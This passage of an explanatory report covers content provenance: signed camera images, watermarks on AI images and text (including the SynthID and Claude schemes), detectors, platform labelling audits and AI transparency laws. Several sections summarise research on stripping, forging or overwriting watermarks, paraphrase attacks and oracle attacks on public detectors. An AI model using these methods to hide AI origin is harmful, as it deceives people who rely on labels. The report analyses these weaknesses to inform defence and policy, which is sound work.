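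If Priya wants a viewable picture instead of raw sensor values, her phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check it, do the minimum processing and add a signature shared by all Reference Images. Outsiders can't tell which phone took a picture or whether two pictures came from the same phone, which protects photographers in dangerous places. If a fake gets through, Apple can revoke that single image, so it could avoid Nikon's choice between leaving a forgery in circulation and cancelling everyone's proof. But everyone must trust one company to run the system, instead of a list of competing authorities.

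Sam Gregory, who works on human rights video at the organisation WITNESS and has argued for such features for more than a decade, calls it the most reliable approach so far to ensuring that a photo shows reality. But the sensor can only record the light that reaches it. Priya's neighbour could photograph an AI-generated flood on a good monitor and get an authentic signature on the picture. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the design. Apple does run a secret AI model that looks for sensor data its sensors would not normally produce, though Gregory's *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) points out that the published design doesn't specify whether the model also looks for photographs of screens.

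Sony, which uses the C2PA format, tries to detect this trick. Its cameras record extra information at the moment of capture, which its service uses to verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. The check covers still photographs but not video. It makes the easiest attack harder, but Sony's page describing the service gives no error rates, so it is difficult to know how often a careful forger would succeed.

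Staged scenes, such as actors on a film set or a street flooded with a fire hose, are three-dimensional too, so depth does not show that a scene is genuine. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a footnote that the service does not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true". Anyone can also post Priya's unaltered picture with a caption that names a different town. A credential can help here, because a signed place and date would contradict the caption. On a Pixel 10 Pro, however, a forger can change the location, among other details, without breaking the signature.

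## Can watermarks and fingerprints withstand an attacker?

A screenshot of Priya's flood photograph would lose the Content Credential but keep a watermark, because the watermark is in the pixels. Good watermarks also usually survive cropping, compression and reposting. But an attacker who tries to remove a watermark often can, and in some tests attackers have also added watermarks to content that never had them.

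### How a picture carries a hidden message

Google's SynthID adds its watermark after the AI model has finished the picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that the encoder works on any picture, so Google can use it with all its image generators and offer it to other companies.

Other methods mark an image as it is generated. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture. These methods hide a pattern in that noise, so they can't mark a photograph that already exists. Audio encoders work much like SynthID's image encoder, but make inaudible changes to sound.

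Watermark designers have to compromise. Stronger changes are easier to detect after editing, but people may start to see them. A longer message can hold more information about the picture, but the encoder has to fit more into the same small changes.

Suppose the encoder hides a message of 100 bits (ones and zeros) that the detector checks for. In an unmarked picture the decoder reads essentially random bits, and about 50 of them match by chance. Fewer than one unmarked picture in 10,000 would match 69 or more, so the detector can report a mark at 69 matches and tolerate 31 errors. With a 30-bit message, the same standard requires 26 matches and tolerates only four errors.

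Watermarks that carry short messages are harder to detect after an attack when false alarms have to be rare. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a large test of image watermarks, shows this with HiDDeN, a 30-bit method from 2018. Averaged over all the attacks, the detector found 82% of HiDDeN's marks when the test allowed one false alarm per ten unmarked images, but only 1% when it allowed one per 100 million.

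### How a text carries a mark

A text watermark works through word choice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several good candidates. In a common scheme described by InfoQ (2026), software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose the favoured ones. The division changes at every step, so no word is always favoured.

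A detector with the key can rebuild each division and count the favoured words. It then calculates

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

where T is the number of words, p is the share of favoured words expected by chance, and g is the number found. The top of the fraction is the surplus over chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so z measures the surplus in typical fluctuations.

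In a text of 200 words with p = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would score that high, so the result is strong evidence that the text is watermarked.

If somebody paraphrases the text and 110 favoured words remain, z falls to about 1.4, and about one unmarked text in eleven scores at least that high. The remaining trace of the watermark is too weak to act on safely. A university that lowered its threshold to catch this text would wrongly flag about 9,000 of every 100,000 unmarked essays, compared with one or two at the higher threshold.

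Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts because z grows only with the square root of the length. If 65% of the words are favoured, z is 4.2 for 200 words but 1.9 for 40 words. At that share, a text needs about 180 words to reach a z of 4. If paraphrasing reduces the share to 55%, it needs 1,600.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the strength of a watermark depends on how much choice the model has between words, as well as on the length of the text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so that word cannot carry a signal. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the watermark than essays do, and text that an AI has only proofread may carry almost none.

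Claude, Anthropic's AI model, uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text changes the source of the randomness instead of pushing the model towards a list of words. A secret key and the preceding words, rather than an ordinary random number, decide between, say, "overcast" and "grey", in a way that still looks random to a reader. The method gives candidate words scores of 0 or 1 and chooses between them in rounds.

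The detector recalculates the scores and averages them. According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research blog, the average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. With a single round, the post's test is the favoured-word formula with p = 0.5. Extra rounds give the detector more evidence per word.

### Who can run the detectors?

Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, when only trusted testers could check for the marks. It has since opened its SynthID Detector to everyone. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that the tool checks images, video and audio from Google and its partners, which include OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, dates the opening to 7 October 2026 and reports more than a million requests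 a day across Google's services. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) says that Google and partners such as Shutterstock and Canva are testing a version that organisations can build into their own systems.

OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, and in October it announced an extension to text in the EU. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and audio for both SynthID and Content Credentials. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because people and platforms can strip both.

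Anthropic restricts access to its text detector. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the kinds of organisation that can apply for access, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. Some business customers can also use the detector to check their own output. The mark contains no information about the user, and a positive result shows only that Claude probably processed the text. For example, Claude's translation of a person's essay carries the mark because Claude chose every word of the translation.

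Mistral, a French AI company, introduced its system on 2 December 2026. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says that marking is always on in its assistant, Vibe, but off by default for developers who use its programming interface or its Studio platform. Anyone can check content on a public page. Mistral warns that its text detector sometimes misses AI-written text and sometimes flags human writing, and that it can flag a whole document because of one AI-written portion.

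Each company's text detector needs that company's key. A teacher checking whether any AI wrote an essay would have to consult several detectors, and would need an approved application to use Anthropic's. Each additional detector adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What ordinary handling does to a mark

In WARP, the broadest recent test of image watermarks, Abud and colleagues evaluated 32 methods against 34 kinds of alteration, using 1,000 images from each of two collections. They set each detector to allow one false alarm in 10,000.

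Many modern methods survived moderate JPEG compression, blur, changes in brightness and small crops. Rotation was much more damaging. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees defeated many marks that had survived everything else, probably because the pattern was no longer where the decoder checks for it. Methods that first realign the picture did better.

Averaged over all the alterations, the detectors found 59% of marks in the smallest pictures (299 pixels square) and 72.5% in the largest (about 2,040 by 1,300). Each decoder shrinks a large picture before reading it, which smooths out some of the damage.

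SynthID was not among the 32 methods. Gowal and colleagues tested the version that Google offers to partners and found that it beat published rivals on picture quality and resistance to common edits. The comparison is Google's own, but the result is plausible for a system designed to withstand everyday handling.

A fixed list of edits is an imperfect guide to what happens to files online. Jia and colleagues report that watermarks often fail when a file takes a route through apps and platforms that the designers did not anticipate.

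### Deliberate removal from images and audio

The most destructive attacks in WARP used another AI model to redraw the picture. These attacks removed most marks that had been added to finished pictures, and for many methods the decoder recovered each bit no more accurately than chance. Marks embedded while the picture was being generated survived much better, especially those made with Gaussian Shading and MaXsive. Tools designed to remove watermarks also damaged the marks heavily while changing the picture relatively little.

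There is less evidence about SynthID itself. *MarkNull* (2026) reports a test on 20 images from one of Google's generators. SynthID withstood one class of attack but failed badly against stronger ones. Twenty images are too few to estimate how often the attacks succeed, but they show that the mark can be removed.

In 2024 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a contest to remove invisible watermarks from images. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry and a separate study of speech watermarks as earlier evidence that attackers can remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

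A year before the contest, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues had argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no strong watermark can resist every attacker. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered text or picture is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that leave the quality intact reasonably often.
- A long series of such changes can lead from the marked item to almost any other good response.

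The attacker then ends up with an item that has no real connection to the marked original. A usable detector rarely flags unmarked items, so it will rarely flag this one. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The third assumption is the most doubtful one for deception. A student may be happy with any good essay on the French Revolution, but a forger who needs a particular executive's face and exact words can't accept any good video. The proof therefore rules out a watermark that always works, but not one that is hard to remove in particular cases. Gowal and colleagues at Google accept much the same limit, writing that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the important attacks difficult and expensive.

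Removing a watermark may leave evidence. *RemTraceNet* (2026) describes a detector that looks for traces of the removal process instead of the watermark, tested on 23 removal methods and ten watermark set-ups. The detector has to be trained on examples of each removal method, and it did worse on watermarks that weren't in its training data. An investigator with time could use it, but a platform couldn't rely on it against a new removal method.

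### Deliberate removal from text

Paraphrasing is the obvious attack on a text watermark, because anybody can ask another AI model to rewrite a passage. Recent tests measure its effect in different ways. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tests three methods on fairly small open models and summarises WaterPark, a larger 2025 study by Liang and colleagues. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a new watermark on two open models, and *Vaporizer* (2026) attacks SynthID-Text among other targets.

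| Test | What the testers paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WaterPark, in Tamim and Khan | Text marked with SynthID-Text | Detection fell from 99.8% to 49.8% |
| WaterPark, in Tamim and Khan | Text marked with ten methods, rewritten once by ChatGPT | Detection below 30% for every method |
| Tamim and Khan | Marked texts that the detector had recognised | 98% to 100% of rewrites lost the mark |
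| *WoE Wrote It?* | Marked text from two models | Detection at 34.9% and 57.0% |
| *Vaporizer* | Text marked with SynthID-Text | Best paraphraser succeeded on 14% |

Tamim and Khan's figures look the most dramatic but come from the fewest texts. They generated 30 marked texts per method, and the detectors missed 70% to 83% of them even when unaltered. The detector for the favoured-word method caught only nine texts, so all 100 successful rewrites for that method came from those nine. WaterPark's detector recognised almost every unaltered SynthID text, so Tamim and Khan's high miss rate probably reflects their small models and particular settings. They also warn of false accusations, because the open-source SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human-written texts (5.4%).

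*Vaporizer* seems to contradict the others, but its 14% removal rate is better read as a minimum. It counts a removal as successful only if the text's score falls below 0.5. If that score is the average that Blopig describes, a text with no trace of the watermark would fall below 0.5 only about half the time. A practical detector would also set its threshold somewhat higher, so it might miss some of the remaining 86%.

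Better AI models make it easier to remove a watermark by rewriting the text. *VOW* (2026) compares swapping synonyms with paraphrasing by two OpenAI models, one of them the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, and finds paraphrasing much more damaging. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its mark, and adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is fair if a person did the rewriting, but much weaker if another AI did.

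### Forged marks

An attacker may want to add a watermark rather than remove one. Someone caught on camera taking a bribe would benefit if a detector reported that AI had made the recording. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) shows that, for existing methods it tested, one leaked watermarked image was enough to make unmarked images pass as marked almost every time. The paper also reports the removal of Gaussian Shading, which had resisted redrawing well in WARP, so resistance to one class of attack is a poor guide to resistance to another.

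A low false-alarm rate does not protect against forged marks, because a rate of one in 10,000 measures only how often an ordinary picture matches by accident.

An attacker could also overwrite a watermark. When Abud and colleagues applied the same method to a picture a second time, the new mark usually erased the old one. Marks made with a secret key could survive if the second mark used a different key, and marks built in during generation were almost unaffected by marks added afterwards. Anyone who obtains the encoder for a method without these protections could therefore replace one company's identifier with another's.

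A forger can also get a genuine mark without a technical attack. An enemy could ask Claude to rewrite a journalist's article and then present the result as proof that the journalist uses AI. The detector would correctly show that Claude had processed the text. The same trick can be used on images, as in Young and colleagues' reversal attack, which relies on a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph. Voss reports that SynthID can identify which regions of a partly edited image carry the mark, so a careful checker could see, for example, that AI had altered only a patch of sky.

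### Why a public detector can help attackers

If anyone can run a detector, an attacker can test each attempt and keep trying until the mark disappears. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. Young and colleagues recommend safeguards before a company opens its detector, such as several watermarks or unique keys. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting how many queries the detector accepts per second. Query limits slow down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, but they don't help if the first attempt works.

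Keeping a detector secret can stop attackers from checking whether they have removed a watermark. In August 2026, within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers were offering tools that supposedly removed Claude's watermark, and one project had over 4,500 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), nobody could verify the claims because Anthropic had not released a detector. Many of the tools stripped metadata or hidden characters, which does not remove a mark that lies in the choice of words.

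Keeping a watermark detector secret stops attackers from checking their work, but it also stops the recipient of a suspicious message from checking it. Secrecy protects text less than it seems to, because an attacker who has another model rewrite the whole passage can reasonably expect to remove the mark without consulting a detector. A detector is more useful to someone attacking a picture, because it is harder to judge by eye whether the removal worked. But Google's mark is of little use to the public unless people can look for it, so opening the detector seems the better choice, even if it makes some removals easier.

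A detector that contains the secret key creates a further risk, because anyone who steals the key could forge watermarks as well as detect them. Cryptographers have designed text watermarks that anyone can check but only the key's owner can create, as with digital signatures. The companies' current text watermarks still need a secret key for checking.

### Why open models can omit the mark

The owner of an online service can watermark all its output, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home controls the software that would add the mark and can switch it off. According to Mistral's page, legitimate customers who host its models themselves have to set up the marking and manage their own keys. A mark built into a model's parameters is harder to skip, but further training can change those parameters. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that determined cheats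 will turn to models they can run themselves, or to services outside the EU that don't mark their text.

Suppose a share *c* of AI-made pictures receives a mark, and each mark survives with probability *D*. Finding no mark on a picture then multiplies the odds that it is AI-made by 1 − *cD*. If 80% receive marks and 90% of those survive, the factor is 0.28, which is useful when sorting ordinary pictures from the internet. Forgers are the people a checker most wants to catch, but if they choose a generator that adds no mark, *c* is zero for their pictures, the factor is 1, and a missing mark provides no information.

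### Why fingerprints collide and cost so much

An attacker can't strip a fingerprint from a file, because the fingerprint is stored in someone else's database. But matching is imprecise. One simple method divides a picture into 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. Compression or a small edit flips a few of these bits, so the software has to accept near matches.

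If a registry accepts any two 64-bit fingerprints that differ in ten bits or fewer, two random fingerprints would match about once in 100 million comparisons, so each search of a billion pictures would produce about ten false matches. Real pictures produce more false matches than random fingerprints because many share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground. A stricter limit would reduce false matches but make it easier for an attacker to alter a picture until it no longer matches. An attacker can also try to create a new picture that matches somebody else's entry.

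At 8 bytes each, a billion fingerprints would take up only 8 gigabytes. But a reviewer needs to see the original to check a possible match, and storing even small copies of 20 kilobytes each would bring the total to 20 terabytes. Video would need far more storage, since a one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames and often a soundtrack. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting can't give the public high-confidence answers, but that it is valuable to investigators who examine important cases by hand.

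### The case for marking anyway

Defenders of watermarks argue that most people never try to remove them. Someone who posts an AI picture as a joke, or shares one they believe is real, has no reason to remove the mark. A later viewer can then use it to find out where the picture came from, even if the person who posted it didn't know. The defenders are probably right about most people, but Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give no figures for how many people try to remove marks, and the rush of removal tools in August shows that some want to.

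The other argument is that a mark can outlast signed metadata, which is why OpenAI adds both to its images.

Young and colleagues expect watermarks and fingerprints to help against hobbyists and other unsophisticated deceivers, but they expect state-backed attackers to defeat both, as well as signed metadata. Fraudsters probably fall in between, since many use whatever tool is cheapest. If that tool adds a watermark and they don't bother to remove it, a bank or platform that looks for watermarks will catch them.

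A watermark helps only if someone checks for it. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run far more often than encoders, because platforms and search engines would check most of the content that people share, and the vast majority of it has never been marked. At that scale, even rare false alarms matter. A detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 unmarked pictures would mislabel 100,000 for every billion it checked.

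## How widely are content labels applied, kept and shown?

A label reaches a viewer only if the software that made the file adds it, the programs and websites along the way keep it, and the last of them shows it. Losses at these steps compound. For example, if AI services labelled 80% of their pictures, half of those labels remained after uploading, and platforms displayed half of the remaining labels, viewers would see a label on 20% of the pictures.

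Few people have counted labelled files, and industry figures usually measure interest, commitments or product capability instead. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports a community of more than 6,000 members, and 82 companies have signed the part of an EU code of practice that covers marking and detection. The 54 products that had passed C2PA's conformance programme by May 2026 can create or check credentials, but certification doesn't show how often people use them to do so.

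Uravation, a Japanese company, has an online tool that estimates whether AI made an image. Of the 31,734 images it counted, 5.8% had C2PA data and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). These shares don't describe the whole web, because people tend to check pictures they already doubt, and some of those pictures have passed through a social network that strips metadata.

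Among images in the same data whose records labelled them as AI-made, only 39.9% scored 70 or more, the "highly likely" range, in Uravation's analysis of the picture itself. For the rest, the surviving label was much better evidence of AI origin than the picture.

### What AI services add

OpenAI and Google attach Content Credentials to the images they generate. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Meta AI instead writes an ordinary metadata tag called Digital Source Type, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. The tag marks the picture as made by AI, but it has no signature, so anyone can edit it. IPTC recommends that every service write both kinds of data, because platforms differ in which they read.

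Several companies also add watermarks and offer tools that look for them. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested these tools with WITNESS in August 2026, just after California began to require them. They covered thirteen companies with enough users to fall under the California law, including Google, Meta, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and TikTok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator.

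Those results are a few months old, and Google and Mistral, both among the thirteen, have since opened public checking tools.

### Cameras, phones and editing programs

Google's Pixel 10 brought signed photographs to an ordinary phone in 2025, and Sony added signing to a professional video camera, the PXW-Z300. Nikon, by contrast, cancelled its certificates. Buyers can get a camera that signs, but neither Google nor Sony has published a count of signed photographs in circulation.

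Apple's Reference Image will probably cover only a small share of iPhone pictures, since the photographer has to choose it in advance. According to Gregory, the camera restarts into a special mode and stores a signed "digital negative", which the photographer must then choose to develop. Someone who films an accident on impulse is unlikely to do this. The feature suits insurance inspectors and photojournalists, who know beforehand that they may need proof.

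Editing programs can sign too. Adobe's and Canva's certificates both turn up in counts of images on news sites, though in tiny numbers.

### How often do platforms show the label?

Indicator has twice checked whether platforms label AI content that people upload. In the first audit, published in October 2025, it put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for AI images, at 55%. Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and that TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

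In a simpler test that month, The Washington Post uploaded one AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, in a notice inside the description. One video is too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows the same gap.

For the second audit, in March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on the same five platforms. The table combines the rates in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* with IPTC's account of what each platform recognised.

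| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Everything from OpenAI, and Meta's tag, but not Google's credentials |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Nothing from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some images from Meta |

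LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled two thirds of the sample and missed one company's output, which suggests each company supplied about a third of the items. On that assumption, YouTube, which Google owns, labelled only about half of the Google-made items. Instagram, which reads Meta's tag but not C2PA data, labelled 15 of roughly 35 images from Meta, its parent company.

The scores depend heavily on which tools generated the test content. LinkedIn and Pinterest would have scored 100% on OpenAI images alone, while a platform that relied on metadata would score zero on images from generators that add no marks. Indicator tested only content from companies that have promised to mark it, so its audit covers the easier cases.

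Pinterest missed Google's credentials because Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software couldn't handle Google's more complex statements. Uploading from a different device also changed some results. Every platform except Instagram did better than in October. Since the second audit, YouTube has started labelling AI videos even when their creators don't disclose them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026).

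### Why uploading strips metadata

When Priya uploads her flood photograph to a social network, the network's software decodes it into a grid of pixels, shrinks the grid to several sizes for phones, laptops and thumbnails, and compresses each version into a new file. The network serves these files instead of the original. The manifest is in a separate block of the original file, so the new files don't include it unless an engineer has set the software to copy that block.

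A resized picture no longer matches the hash in the manifest, so copying the manifest isn't enough. The platform could solve this by signing a new manifest that cites the old one, as Priya's editing program did after she cropped the picture. It would need a certificate, a secure place for the key and a signature for each version.

Manifests also increase file size. A 20-kilobyte manifest would add 0.5% to a four-megabyte original but 50% to a 40-kilobyte thumbnail, and a large platform serves billions of thumbnails. To send less data, a platform could keep the manifest in its own database and show viewers a label or link beside the picture, but anyone who saved the picture would get a file without the manifest.

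Platforms also have a good reason to strip some metadata. Photographs often record where they were taken, and removing the location protects people who post pictures taken at home.

### Signed images on news sites

News publishers control their own websites and have more reason than most to prove that their pictures are real. IPTC's Metawatch project downloads images from news sites around the world and checks each for a C2PA manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one in the summer of 2026, compared with 0.09% in mid-May.

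Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six of the other 11, Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker or news publisher had signed any of them, though one of the Adobe manifests could cite an earlier one from a camera. In this sample, a credential on a news site was more likely to show that AI had made an illustration than that a photojournalist had taken a picture. Most of the 11 were on the sites of smaller outlets, in countries such as Kazakhstan, Mauritania and Chad.

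Thirteen of the manifests passed validation. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one had a good signature but no longer matched its picture. IPTC says such mismatches are typically caused by a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of a site's files around the world and often recompresses them to load faster. A publisher can therefore sign its photographs correctly and still have them fail validation because of a setting meant to speed up loading.

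In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, 小寺 (2026) reports from an industry meeting in Tokyo that Japanese broadcasters cannot carry C2PA data over the air. 小寺 argues from the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster that the purpose of C2PA is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that footage is real.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems ("providers") to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read and detect. Organisations that use these systems ("deployers") must tell people when content is a deepfake, or when it is AI-written text on a matter of public interest that no human has reviewed.

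The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers must disclose a deepfake in a way viewers can see or hear without special tools, no later than when they first encounter it. A hidden mark from the provider doesn't meet this duty. Providers don't have to mark source code, very short strings of text, or output from tools that only assist with standard editing. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons is not a deployer, so the disclosure duty doesn't apply to a private individual who posts one on social media.

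These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December, three days before this was written, to start marking. All the audits above predate that deadline. Providers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities will do most of the enforcing. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), Poland's authority was the first in the EU to open, on 28 October, while officials were still writing the common technical standards for marking and detection.

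A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June, fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply, while others have to show compliance another way and may get more requests for information. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the two main methods are signed and timestamped metadata, which signatories add wherever the file format allows it, and an imperceptible watermark, which they add to everything except text shorter than 200 tokens.

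Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not generally require social networks to keep or display the marks on AI-generated content. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks, but leaves them considerable choice. A platform can therefore discard the metadata that a company added to comply with the law.

### California and Asia

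California's AI Transparency Act covers more of the chain and takes effect in three stages. Since 2 August 2026, companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users have had to offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure. The disclosure gives the company, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The Act doesn't cover text.

A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, adds rules on keeping and showing labels. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it exists and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip it, as far as technically feasible. Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer generators that leave out the disclosure. From 2028, makers of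 new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state must build in a hidden disclosure, on by default, that users can turn off.

China has required visible labels and hidden metadata since September 2025. Its platforms must check uploads for that metadata, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. India's rules, in force since February 2026, require prominent labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata on synthetic content. Large social networks there must also ask users to declare such content and check what they declare. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to tell users that output is AI-generated, but the government has promised at least a year's grace before it imposes fines.

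### Can anyone make a mark that is extremely hard to remove?

California's law requires the hidden disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The European Commission uses milder wording. It describes the required methods as "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The law firm PLMJ describes the watermark in the EU code as difficult to remove.

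Signed metadata can't meet the California standard alone, because a screenshot removes it. Watermarks do better but still fall short. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped, according to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters (EBU, 2026). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. EBU staff also saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Cropping an image or photographing a screen takes no expertise. In the watermark tests described in the previous section, redrawing a picture with another AI model removed most marks that a company adds after generation.

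No company can literally meet the law's demand for permanence, so the words "technically feasible" make the law workable. They also make it vague, because a company with a weak watermark can argue that nothing better exists. The EU code is more realistic in accepting that no single method is reliable enough and asking for two. It also sensibly exempts short text, where a watermark gives only weak evidence.

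Regulators could make the standard testable by listing ordinary changes that a mark must survive, such as cropping away a third of the picture or recompressing it for a social network, and setting a maximum rate of false alarms. They could then determine whether Meta's detector passes. The test would still not cover deliberate attackers, who can choose a change that isn't on the list, or generators that add no mark.

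### Can a credential expose a source?

Durable labels also worry people who need to hide where a file came from. WITNESS describes the danger in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026), and Masnick (2026), a technology journalist, quotes one of its scenarios. A documentary maker installs editing software that her distributors require, and enters her name, email address and country. The software attaches those details to every file she exports, and the switch that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file still contains her name.

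Provenance data can expose people without any use of AI or breach of the C2PA standard. Names are added through an optional identity extension, which C2PA keeps separate from its core specification. WITNESS says a government could require journalists to register their identities before their work can carry a verified credential, without changing the standard. Even without names, a state could collect months of an activist's published photographs and work out the person's movements from places, times and device details, none of which is sensitive alone.

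C2PA says its specification already includes privacy protections. Its *Due Diligence Actions* describes the standard as opt-in and lists anonymous signing, pseudonymous signing and the removal of personal details from a credential. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) describes a photographer who wants to prove affiliation with a news agency without being identifiable, even to the agency, because a court might demand the name. Google's Pixel 10 partly addresses this by using each signing certificate only once, so that photographs can't be linked by a shared certificate.

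C2PA and WITNESS are mostly arguing about different things. A careful company can build a tool that protects the filmmaker, as C2PA says, but WITNESS is also right that a careless one can sell a compliant tool that doesn't. The standard is opt-in, but the filmmaker's distributors made the choice for her, and she never saw the setting. C2PA could settle much of the dispute by refusing to certify any product that attaches a person's name by default.

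Current law mostly requires labels to identify the AI system. The EU code advises against putting personal data in the extra metadata it recommends, and California bars its detection tools from revealing personal provenance data. California's unique identifier could still lead back to a user if the AI company keeps a record of who made what, and a court or hacker might obtain that record. WITNESS supports AI transparency rules in general but argues for limits on what the labels record.

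### Why would a platform bother?

Platforms' priorities explain most of the missing labels in the audits. Software exists to read C2PA data, and Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement the standard "tomorrow" if they make it a priority. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, conceded that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Hany Farid, an image forensics researcher at Berkeley, concluded from the first audit that labelling is not the platforms' highest priority.

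When a platform strips the credential from Priya's photograph, the picture looks the same, so she and her followers may never notice. This hurts the reader who later wonders whether the flood was real, or the newspaper whose signed picture now looks no different from a fake. The platform saves some storage and engineering time. Displaying labels can also annoy people who post AI content, which may be why YouTube has promised that its labels won't affect a video's recommendations or earnings.

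Browsers refuse to connect to a website whose certificate is unlogged, so its owner finds out at once. Platforms can't treat unsigned pictures the same way, because on the figures above they would reject about 94% of the images in Uravation's count and 99.8% of those on news sites. Browser makers also had to get only a few hundred certificate authorities to comply, while signed photographs depend on every maker of cameras, phones and editing programs, and billions of older pictures will never have a signature.

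The audits suggest that pledges alone haven't changed these incentives much. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's Act, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an interest in saying so, but Instagram's record supports his claim.

California's 2027 duty will be the first in American law to penalise platforms for stripping labels. Much will depend on how the word "knowingly" is interpreted, because a platform could argue that its resizing software drops metadata as a side effect and that nobody decided to remove any particular credential. The five platforms in Indicator's audits will find that defence hard to maintain, because evidence of the problem has been public since October 2025.

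## Do people act on labels and registers?

Platforms lose or hide most labels, but some reach viewers. Researchers test their effect by showing volunteers mocked-up posts, with and without labels, and asking what they believe. AI labels modestly lower belief in fake pictures. They also affect how people judge true posts and unlabelled posts, and these side effects could outweigh the benefit when labels are rare.

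### How much less do people believe a labelled fake?

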